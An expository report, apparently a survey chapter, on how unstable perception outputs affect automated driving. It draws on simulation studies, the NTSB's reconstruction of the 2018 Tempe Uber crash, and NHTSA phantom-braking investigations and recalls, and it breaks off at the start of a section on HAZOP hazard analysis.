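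In CARLA tests on 100 routes of about 300 metres each, collisions fell from 5.06 to 1.91 per kilometre, variation in the planned path's curvature fell by a third, and steering jerk fell by 16%. A simpler version that ignored the scene reduced collisions to 2.04 per kilometre, so most of that reduction did not depend on recognising the scene. The results do not prove that steadier paths caused the drop in collisions, because the smoothed examples may also have taught the model better speeds.

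Training a model to produce better individual plans can also make its successive plans less consistent. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), training on additional scored paths raised a combined driving score from 50.8 to 56.1 on a difficult test, but a score for comfort across successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3 in the simulated continuations of the scenes. The training scored each path separately, so it did not reward consistency between successive paths.

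### Errors measured from real detectors

An invented error model lets a tester vary one fault at a time, but real detectors may fail in other ways. The follow-up study *PEM* fitted its error model to Apollo's perception on nuScenes recordings. It then tested Apollo 5.0 with errors from a camera alone, a laser scanner alone, and a camera, laser scanner and radar combined.

In one scenario a pedestrian jaywalked, in another the car approached a slower vehicle, and a third combined the two. The researchers ran each combination of scenario and sensors 500 times. The table shows how often the car came within one metre of an obstacle, which they considered as serious as a collision.

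| Sensors | Jaywalking pedestrian | Slower vehicle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Laser scanner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, laser scanner and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, so missed detections do not explain its failures. *PEM* attributes them to large position errors that prevented Apollo from predicting the collision. The detection rate may have been similar despite these errors partly because the matching rule counted an object as detected even if the system placed it up to 10 metres from its true position. The 2020 tests found position errors almost harmless, but the researchers chose the size of those errors by hand. Those tests also used a different version of Apollo, so the change in outcome can't be attributed to the errors alone.

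The camera did better with both the slower vehicle and the pedestrian present than with the pedestrian alone, because the car drove more slowly. The error model could not create phantom objects, so the zeros for the other sensors don't measure unnecessary braking. The model also drew a new position error in each frame, whereas a real detector may misplace an object in the same direction for several seconds.

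*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to imitate the errors of three camera-based detectors, including false and duplicate detections. With typical imitated errors, a learned planner planned a path that led to a collision in 3.4% to 3.6% of scenes, close to the rate with the real detectors. The paper then searched for the most harmful errors that were still plausible according to the network. These errors raised the collision rate to between 5.9% and 6.3%, an increase of up to 85%. They mainly affected speed, causing sudden braking or acceleration.

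The search shows that realistic errors can cause dangerous plans, but not how often they occur. The test was also open-loop and did not model how errors persist or change over time, so it can't show whether a good detection in the next frame would have corrected the plan.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) ran a real detector on images from 1,440 recorded moments and passed the results to two published planners. IDM, a simple car-following model, changed its response at too few moments to compare the planners' rankings. Many detection errors may therefore have no immediate effect on a plan. However, the researchers restarted the planner at each moment, so the test could not show errors building up.

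*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) ran a real detector, YOLOv8s, in a closed-loop driving simulation. The car drove 155 routes with three random seeds each. The detector's output controlled the brakes, while a separate program steered. The system estimated the time to collision from the growth of each bounding box over half a second, so jitter in box size could affect braking.

The study counted how often the vehicle failed to brake when it needed to and how often it braked hard unnecessarily. Both errors were least frequent with a method that ran the detector where a hypothetical object would change the vehicle's plan.

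### When the simulator gives different results

Running a simulated test twice can give different results even if the tester adds no errors. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that tests in the CARLA simulator varied significantly when run from the same starting conditions. Collisions and heavy use of the computer's resources contributed most to the variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists concurrency as another cause, because programs that run side by side do not always finish in the same order.

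The driving software can also vary between runs. When *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Apollo in the SVL simulator (formerly LGSVL), many failures were not fully reproducible, partly because Apollo was not deterministic. Piazzoni and colleagues also ran Apollo in this simulator, so their repeated runs averaged over this variation as well as over the errors they added.

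Estimates of how many simulated driving tests give inconsistent results vary widely. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the share was 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of CARLA scenarios were potentially inconsistent.

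Even the lower figures matter for small improvements. Suppose 5% of Bench2Drive's 220 routes were equally likely to succeed or fail. If two equally good models each drove all the routes once, the difference in their success counts would have a standard deviation of about two routes. If a third of the routes were like this, it would be about six. MomAD's gain of about three routes could therefore be partly or entirely due to chance, although chance is a less likely explanation because MomAD improved both base models.

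Repeated runs make such comparisons more reliable. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), updating a driving model's commands 20 times per second instead of 10 raised route completion from 82% to 94%. But the car also received more penalties, so the change in its overall driving score was within the spread between runs.

Repeating a run in one simulator cannot correct for that simulator's faults. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that failures found in one simulator usually can't be reproduced in another, and shows a lane-keeping model taking quite different paths in different simulators. If a pattern of flicker causes a simulated crash, a tester should repeat the run many times with and without the flicker, then test the same pattern in a second simulator.

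## A crash investigation: Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had recorded how its software labelled her and where it expected her to go. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses these records to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. Unlike a simulated crash, the collision cannot be rerun with one error removed.

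The car was a Volvo SUV with a laser scanner (lidar) on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, or 20 m/s. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

### The last six seconds

The speeds, labels and predicted paths in the table come from the NTSB. "Other" means an unknown object. The distances are estimates based on the investigators' measurements and the recorded speeds. The last column shows the constant deceleration that would have stopped the car just before it reached the pedestrian, ignoring any delay in the brakes. Police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on this road.

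| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance to impact | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | 107 m | Vehicle (radar) | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | 99 m | Other (lidar) | Static | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | 80 m | Vehicle | Static | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | 72 to 52 m | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane | 2.8 to 3.8 |
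| 2.6 | 44.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Static | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | 28 m | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane: emergency recognised, braking suppressed | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | 4 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane: suppression ends, alarm sounds | Impossible |
| 0 | 39 | 0 m | | | |

For the first three seconds after the sensors first detected her, the car could have stopped in time by braking at 4 m/s² or less. It slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

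### How a new label erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and from a "goal", meaning where objects with that label usually go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

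NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, says that each time an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. With only Herzberg's current position, the software could not calculate her speed and heading, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label then stayed the same, the software began a new history and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

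The software had already lost track of the pedestrian's movement once. The radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar first detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object of unknown speed.

The pedestrian entered the lane beside the car's about 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane by 1.5 seconds before impact. The lanes are 4.1 metres wide, so she was walking at about 1.7 m/s. If the software had projected that movement forward from 3.9 seconds, it would have placed her near the middle of the car's lane when the car arrived. Braking at 2.7 m/s² would then have been enough to avoid hitting her.

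At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right. This would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right, towards the gap the car was going to use. Within 0.3 seconds the plan was no longer possible.

The system tracked something at her position until the crash, unlike in the kind of flicker where a detector loses an object altogether. The changing label became dangerous because the path predictor treated each new label as a new object. Simulations that imitated the crash by repeatedly breaking a pedestrian's track produced the same failure to predict a crossing.

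Unstable labels were not the only cause of the wrong predictions. The "bicycle" label lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for a new history to form. She would have moved almost two metres sideways in that time, yet the software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. A stable but wrong label could therefore also have led to a late response.

Labelling Herzberg as a pedestrian would have helped only if the label had lasted. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from their observed movement, but only while it continuously labelled them as pedestrians. It never labelled Herzberg as one. The published timeline contains no confidence scores, so it can't show whether her labels changed because two scores were almost equal or for some other reason.

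### Why the software waited to brake

When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could end the delay by taking over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. The car travelled about 18.7 metres (61 feet) during that second.

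Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the wait because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The concern had some basis. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022), an independent analysis of the crash, cites a press report that frequent braking and swerving had given one operator a mild concussion.

Uber also faced commercial pressure to make the ride smoother. Macrae cites reports of a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Business Insider cited employees and documents indicating that Uber had turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive on a planned ride.

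The wait was a crude filter against false alarms. It lasted one second whether an object had just appeared or, as in this case, the sensors had been detecting it for more than four seconds.

Its effect depends on how hard the car would otherwise have braked. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash. Full braking at 9 m/s² would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had responded instantly. But the software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 30 mph.

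The car could have missed her by slowing down, without stopping. Macrae cites a police calculation that she needed to walk another 2.1 feet (0.64 metres) to clear it, which would have taken about 0.4 seconds at her walking speed. Braking within the software's limits would have delayed the car by only about 0.1 seconds, so removing the wait without changing those limits would probably not have prevented the collision, though it would have made the impact less severe.

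When the wait ended, the software still did not brake hard, because its design allowed emergency braking only if that could prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

### The operator and the missing safeguards

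The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

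Investigators also held Uber responsible for relying on its operators' attention without doing enough to help them maintain it. People are poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails, yet Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture.

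Its other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently. But operators regularly encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it, so Uber could have anticipated the situation.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Fortune (2018), reporting the investigators' preliminary findings, said Uber did this to reduce "erratic behavior". According to the final report, however, the reason was that Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands.

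Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. With Volvo's system, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. In the 17 successful cases, slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested a standard car of the same model on a track. The car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

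These safeguards matter because Uber was testing unfinished software and had to expect it to make mistakes. The NTSB criticised Uber for failing to manage the risk from those mistakes. It did not require the software to label every pedestrian correctly.

### Uber's changes and its replay of the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The path predictor now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, although the label could still affect the predicted path. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

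Uber gradually shortened and then removed the one-second wait. The new software could brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe, and could build up braking four times as fast. After Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands, Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on. Uber also returned to two operators per car, installed a system that detected when the driver looked away, and created a separate safety department.

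Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the wait, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph. At the lower speed, the software can therefore decide whether to brake later, when the pedestrian is closer and her path is clearer. The result doesn't show that Uber could have removed the wait at 45 mph without causing more false alarms.

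Uber also replayed the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. That version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and, according to Uber, prevented the crash.

The replay supports the new design as a whole, but it doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history helped. The new software also recognised her correctly, so the replay did not test what would happen if the labels kept changing. A more informative experiment would have fed the original sequence of labels into the new path predictor, first with only the history rule changed and then with the crossing goal added.

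### What one crash can prove

The Tempe records show how unstable labels can contribute to a death. When the pedestrian's label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement and so predicted the wrong path for her. It then recognised the danger too late to prevent the crash with the braking it allowed. Investigators could check each step against the car's records and Uber's description of the design.

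Proving that stable labels would have prevented the crash is harder. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) use the Tempe crash to explain why a log alone may not identify the faulty component. A wrong path could come from the changing labels, the path predictor, or both. They propose replacing one component's output at a time with an ideal output in simulation, to see whether the crash still happens. Their tool identified the faulty component in every test on open-source driving software, but they did not apply it to Uber's system.

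In a later crash, another car struck a pedestrian, who then entered the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the robotaxi detected her only intermittently until 0.3 seconds before it hit her. Its software was designed to treat an unclassified occupied space as a pedestrian, which is safer than ignoring an "other" object, but it detected the imminent collision only 0.41 seconds beforehand. The robotaxi could have narrowly avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

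After the impact, the robotaxi moved off with her trapped underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the vehicle had recent information that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. As in Tempe, the software did not use what it had recorded moments earlier.

Neither crash shows how often unstable outputs cause harm. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if those trips were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of fatal crashes would run from one in two million trips to one in 9,000. The rate also depends on the operators, who may have prevented other collisions. To estimate how often changing labels led to a wrong path, engineers would have to search the fleet's recordings for every pedestrian who crossed in front of a car, including those the cars passed safely.

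## Complaints, defect investigations and recalls over braking with nothing ahead

Complaints about phantom braking cover millions of vehicles, but they almost never come with a car's own record of its labels and predictions, like the one investigators had for the single crash in Tempe.

Drivers in the United States can complain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. If the agency sees a pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the manufacturer for records. It can then close the case, upgrade it to a more detailed engineering analysis, or press the manufacturer for a recall, which for software may just mean an update.

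### Emergency braking, cruise control and robotaxis

People use "phantom braking" for faults in three functions. Automatic emergency braking runs in the background while a person drives, and brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent. Adaptive cruise control sets the car's speed while it is switched on, and slows the car when it detects a slower vehicle ahead. In a robotaxi, software controls all braking. Investigations of robotaxis concern braking harder than the situation required, often with a real cyclist or motorcyclist nearby.

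The difference affects how much evidence each system should need before it acts. An emergency brake should rarely operate, so it can require strong evidence. Cruise control has to adjust the speed constantly, so it can brake more gently on weaker evidence, and the driver can override it with the accelerator.

### Tesla: slowdowns under cruise control

NHTSA's investigation of 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years ran from 16 February 2022 to 29 June 2026. The closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), limits the case to Tesla's cruise control and the Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems. It excludes emergency braking, which is active whether or not these systems are on and gives audible and visible warnings when it intervenes.

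NHTSA received 1,182 reports from owners and 25,731 from Tesla, which came to 25,900 after it removed duplicates. In a typical report, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. The braking could have been as mild as 1.5 m/s² (10 mph lost over three seconds) or as strong as 8.9 m/s² (20 mph over one second), which is about the most that the Volvo in Tempe could achieve. Drivers usually ended the braking by pressing the accelerator. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

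Two pieces of evidence suggest that the cameras were involved. Many drivers reported sunny conditions and shadows on the road, and NHTSA found that some of the slowdowns in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A camera-based system can misclassify a shadow as an object, and without radar the car has one fewer independent sensor for checking what the cameras detect. But Tesla was also selling more of these cars and changing their software during this period, so the timing alone can't show that removing the radar caused the slowdowns.

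Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected slowing. Reports fell to 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the investigation because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

An investigation can end for reasons unrelated to the braking. EVMagz reports that NHTSA closed a case about emergency braking in 6,971 Fisker Ocean SUVs because the bankrupt manufacturer had supplied no further information. NHTSA's standard reservation about defects appeared in the same wording in that case.

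### Daimler: emergency braking in heavy trucks

In October 2025, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of false automatic emergency braking in about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks, built by Daimler Truck North America for model years 2017 to 2022. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 reports that may relate to the problem. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by five miles per hour.

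The trucks had four emergency braking systems. Three were versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance, and NHTSA found that they failed at similar rates. The fourth, Wabco's OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims on the same models and model years. This comparison is more informative than one between different manufacturers' trucks, because these trucks were alike and probably did similar work.

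OnGuard's lower rate suggests that much of the false braking was avoidable, unless OnGuard also missed more real obstacles. A fair comparison would therefore include how often each system failed to brake when it should have. Differences in reporting could also explain part of the gap, for instance if fleets took complaints about OnGuard to Wabco instead of Daimler.

### Honda and other carmakers

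Honda's emergency braking has been in dispute for longer. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of the 2017 to 2022 CR-V and the 2018 to 2022 Accord. CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported* reports about 3 million vehicles and 2,876 complaints. NHTSA had received 1,294 of the complaints directly, and 31 of those alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Across all its sources, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 incidents with an injury, so some of the injuries may have come from the braking itself, without a collision.

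Honda suggested that some customers did not properly understand the system and its limits, but many owners told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal.

Honda's description of the problem changed within a week. On 24 July 2026, its *2018–20 Accord/2017–19 CR-V CMBS Software Update* (2026) told technicians that "software programming issues" might cause unexpected deceleration. In the 31 July version, Honda (2026) no longer mentioned a fault and described the update as a way "to enhance driver experience" by changing when and how strongly the car slows. It also made clear that the update covers emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and a system that keeps the car from leaving the road. The update does not cover the newest cars in NHTSA's investigation, the 2020 to 2022 CR-V and the 2021 and 2022 Accord.

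Owners of the same models and years as those in the update had sued Honda. Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda* reports that a jury decided for the company, more than eight years after the first lawsuit in 2018. Honda had acknowledged that the system was imperfect but argued that this did not make it legally defective, and pointed to the limits described in its owner's manuals. The verdict settles Honda's liability in that case but doesn't show what made the cars brake.

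A separate investigation covers about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport cars. NHTSA had 475 reports, three alleging a crash, when it upgraded the investigation in January 2025. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records that Honda gave the same explanation about customers' understanding, and it includes the same accounts that dealers could not reproduce the problem.

The Volkswagen Atlas investigation followed a similar course. NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation of 156,376 cars in December 2024, according to its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). *Volkswagen Preliminary Evaluation PE23017*, a copy of the agency's summary, states that NHTSA had reviewed 264 reports, eight alleging an injury and two involving a crash, and that it moved the case to an engineering analysis of the 2019 model.

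In an earlier case, NHTSA began investigating more than 550,000 Nissan Rogues in 2019. Claims Journal reported over 840 complaints, 14 crashes and five injuries at the time. Nissan had already offered a free software update, and NHTSA set out to examine both the cause of the braking and whether Nissan had responded adequately.

*Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that eleven drivers in France filed a legal complaint about cars whose emergency brakes had allegedly stopped them without warning. One driver described a sudden stop on a motorway at 100 km/h. The Transport Ministry was investigating possible software or sensor faults. By September, a drivers' association was accusing the government of inaction, according to Breizh-info's *Freinages fantômes* (2026).

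### Cruise and Zoox: robotaxi recalls

Robotaxi companies can examine their software's records, and their recall reports give more specific causes. In August 2024, Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its US vehicles because they might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists three possible causes. The software could wrongly predict the path of the road user behind, the robotaxi's sensors could become less precise at such close range, or the software could react to an unrelated supposed risk ahead.

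Among these cases, the loss of precision at close range comes nearest to documented output instability. Small position errors can cause large speed errors, so a motorcycle following at a steady distance could appear to be closing in fast. Cruise did not publish the measurements needed to tell whether this happened or how many of the incidents each cause explained.

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) mentions 7,632 hard-braking events. The count used thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, so it includes stops that may have prevented a crash and is not a count of phantom braking. NHTSA concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

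Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related. It disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion, arguing that its vehicles braked unexpectedly far less often than human drivers, and said it had agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation. Its remedy changed perception, prediction and planning together, so it isn't possible to tell from the reported fall in hard braking which part had been at fault.

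Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 258 vehicles in March 2025, after motorcycles struck two of its test cars from behind within five days in April 2024. In Las Vegas, according to Zoox, a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. According to Claims Journal (2025), the wider problem involved cyclists in or near an adjacent crosswalk. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the car and crossed from the left to the right side of its lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard.

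A real road user was beside or behind the car in both crashes, so neither involved a phantom object. The San Francisco crash came from a prediction error, and the Las Vegas crash came from an excessive response to a cyclist. Unstable perception could have contributed to either, since noisy position estimates can make a cyclist seem to turn towards the car, but Zoox did not report this.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to two problems in Zoox's software. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox told the agency that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024. It had initially judged that the problems were not defects, because it considered the situations rare and the consequences minor.

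### What the investigations reveal about the cause

None of these cases establishes that flicker caused a vehicle to brake.

| Vehicles | Cause given | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | None, though shadows and the move to cameras alone are clues | Unknown, possibly perception |
| Daimler trucks | NHTSA suspects that the system misidentifies objects | Possibly false detection, with no sign of whether it is steady or unstable |
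| Honda CR-V and Accord | "Software programming issues", removed from the later bulletin | Unknown |
| Honda Insight and Passport, Volkswagen Atlas, Nissan Rogue, Fisker Ocean, the French cars | None | Unknown |
| Cruise robotaxis | Wrong prediction, less precise sensing or a false risk ahead | Prediction and perception errors, in unknown proportions |
| Zoox, Las Vegas | Excessive reaction to a real cyclist | Wrong response to a real object |
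| Zoox, San Francisco | Collision wrongly expected | Prediction error |

Different faults can feel the same to a driver. Suppose a car with a ten-frame-per-second camera slows for two seconds. Its detector might have mistaken a shadow for a car in all 20 frames. Or it might have made that mistake in every other frame, often enough to satisfy a rule requiring detections in three of five frames, while the tracker filled the gaps. Or it might have correctly detected a truck in the next lane that the software predicted would cut in.

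Each fault needs a different remedy. Requiring three detections in a row, for example, would stop the braking only in the flickering case.

The pattern of braking is also a poor clue. Slow flicker can make a car alternate between braking and accelerating, as in the simulated example. Tesla drivers typically described a single slowdown, but they had usually pressed the accelerator, which would have cut short any alternation.

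A dealer's failure to reproduce the braking does not prove that the output was unstable. The detector's score may have been close to the threshold, where slightly different light could push it to the other side. But a detector that reliably mistakes one particular shadow for a car would also behave normally once the shadow had moved.

Better evidence is sometimes stored in the car. Honda's response to NHTSA lists the details to be supplied for each incident, including traffic, debris, nearby overpasses and construction plates (metal road plates are also used in mandatory tests for false activation). The list also covers any data recovered from the vehicle, the stored braking event closest to the incident, and whether Honda judged that this event matched the complaint. The stored event could confirm that the system braked, but distinguishing flicker from a steady false detection would also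 require the raw detections and scores from each frame.

According to Silicon UK's *US Regulator Asks For More Data In Zoox Self-Driving Probe*, NHTSA's 13 requests to Zoox included the number of hard-braking events, a timeline of each incident, and videos and graphical reconstructions. Most drivers could not provide this much data, which probably helps explain why the robotaxi recalls have named causes while most of the other cases do not.

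### Why more complaints need not mean more braking

The next table compares complaints that owners or drivers sent directly to NHTSA. The rates are calculated from the agency's counts and the estimated number of vehicles.

| Vehicles | Complaints to NHTSA | Per 100,000 vehicles | Complaints alleging a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 1,182 | 170 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 | 43 | 31 |
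| Honda Insight and Passport | 106 | 36 | 3 |
| Daimler trucks | 32 | 13 | 3 |

Tesla has the highest rate of complaints and no crashes, while Daimler has the lowest rate and the largest share of crashes. One explanation is that false braking is more dangerous in a truck. Another is that Tesla owners report minor slowdowns, while truck drivers and their employers rarely contact NHTSA unless something serious happens. Both may be true. Dividing crashes by complaints doesn't give the probability that a false activation will cause a crash, because unreported activations aren't counted.

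If drivers of some car models report false braking more often than drivers of others, a ranking by complaints can easily be the reverse of a ranking by false braking. Suppose there are 100,000 cars each of models A and B, each driven 12,000 miles a year. Model A brakes falsely once every 10,000 miles, and its drivers report one incident in 100. Model B brakes falsely once every 2,000 miles, but its drivers report only one in 1,000. In a year, model A has 120,000 incidents and 1,200 complaints, while model B has five times as many incidents (600,000) but half as many complaints (600).

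Interpreting the reports also requires knowing how far the vehicles were driven, but NHTSA's summaries count vehicles instead of miles. If each of the 695,000 Teslas had covered 40,000 miles with cruise control on, the 25,900 reports would amount to one every 1.1 million miles. At 4,000 miles each, they would amount to one every 107,000 miles. Long-haul trucks cover far more miles per year than most cars, so they can have a high rate of reports per vehicle even if their rate per mile is low.

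The overlap between two lists of complaints gives a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from both. For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA had 106 complaints and Honda had 412, but only 475 remained after NHTSA removed duplicates. If each duplicate was a car on both lists, Honda's list included 43 of NHTSA's 106 complaints, or about 41%. If it also included 41% of all incidents that owners thought worth reporting, about 1,000 cars were affected (412/0.41), roughly twice the number counted. This estimate is probably still too low, because owners who complain to one organisation are more likely to complain to the other, and many complain to neither.

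Publicity also affects the number of complaints. NHTSA had 99 Tesla complaints by the end of 2021 and received another 215 in the first 47 days of 2022. It noted that complaints coincided with an earlier recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Owners who read about phantom braking learn that others have experienced it and where to report it, so complaints can rise even if the cars behave as before.

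This also makes the later decline hard to interpret. Tesla released its updates within weeks of the investigation's opening, when public attention was high. The updates may have removed most of the slowdowns, which would fit the very low numbers in 2025 and 2026. But public interest also faded, and drivers may have got used to pressing the accelerator or stopped using cruise control on roads where it had failed. Tesla could separate these explanations by comparing unexplained slowdowns per mile in its cars' logs before and after the updates.

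### Why the danger depends on the vehicle behind

Unexpected braking on an empty road may only startle the driver, but the same braking in dense traffic can cause a rear-end collision. A simple calculation shows how the danger grows. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at the same speed. The one in front brakes, and the driver behind brakes in exactly the same way after a reaction time r. The gap between them shrinks by

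speed lost × r.

| Speed lost by the vehicle in front | Gap lost if r = 1 second | Gap lost if r = 2 seconds | Gap lost if r = 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 2 m | 4 m | 7 m |
| 10 mph | 4 m | 9 m | 13 m |
| 20 mph | 9 m | 18 m | 27 m |
| 60 mph, to a complete stop | 27 m | 54 m | 80 m |

A driver following one second behind at 60 mph has a gap of 27 metres. If the vehicle in front slows by 20 mph and the driver takes two seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 18 metres and the vehicles do not collide. If the vehicle in front stops completely, the driver hits it. This fits NHTSA's conclusion in the Tesla case that the cars had not lost enough distance to the vehicles behind to cause a collision. For the trucks, the average slowdown matters less than how often a truck slows by much more than Daimler's figure of 5 mph.

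An attentive driver who sees an obstacle ahead can prepare to brake, but false braking gives no warning before the brake lights come on, so the driver behind may react late. A loaded truck following a car may also be unable to brake as hard as the car, so the gap would shrink more than the table shows.

Caradisiac's *Les freinages fantômes* (2026) describes emergency braking malfunctions as particularly dangerous for motorcyclists. In both Zoox crashes from April 2024, the motorcyclist was already gaining on the car when it braked. A rider going 5 m/s faster than the car ahead closes the gap by five metres for every second of reaction time, and the car's braking closes it faster still. The same unnecessary stop might have been harmless if the nearest vehicle had been 50 metres behind.

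## Hazard analysis and rules: when instability counts as dangerous

Complaints and recalls come only after vehicles are on the road, but engineers can use hazard analysis to look for dangerous situations before a system goes into use. One common method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s, where analysts considered what would happen if a pipe carried too much liquid, too little or none.

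### How HAZOP works

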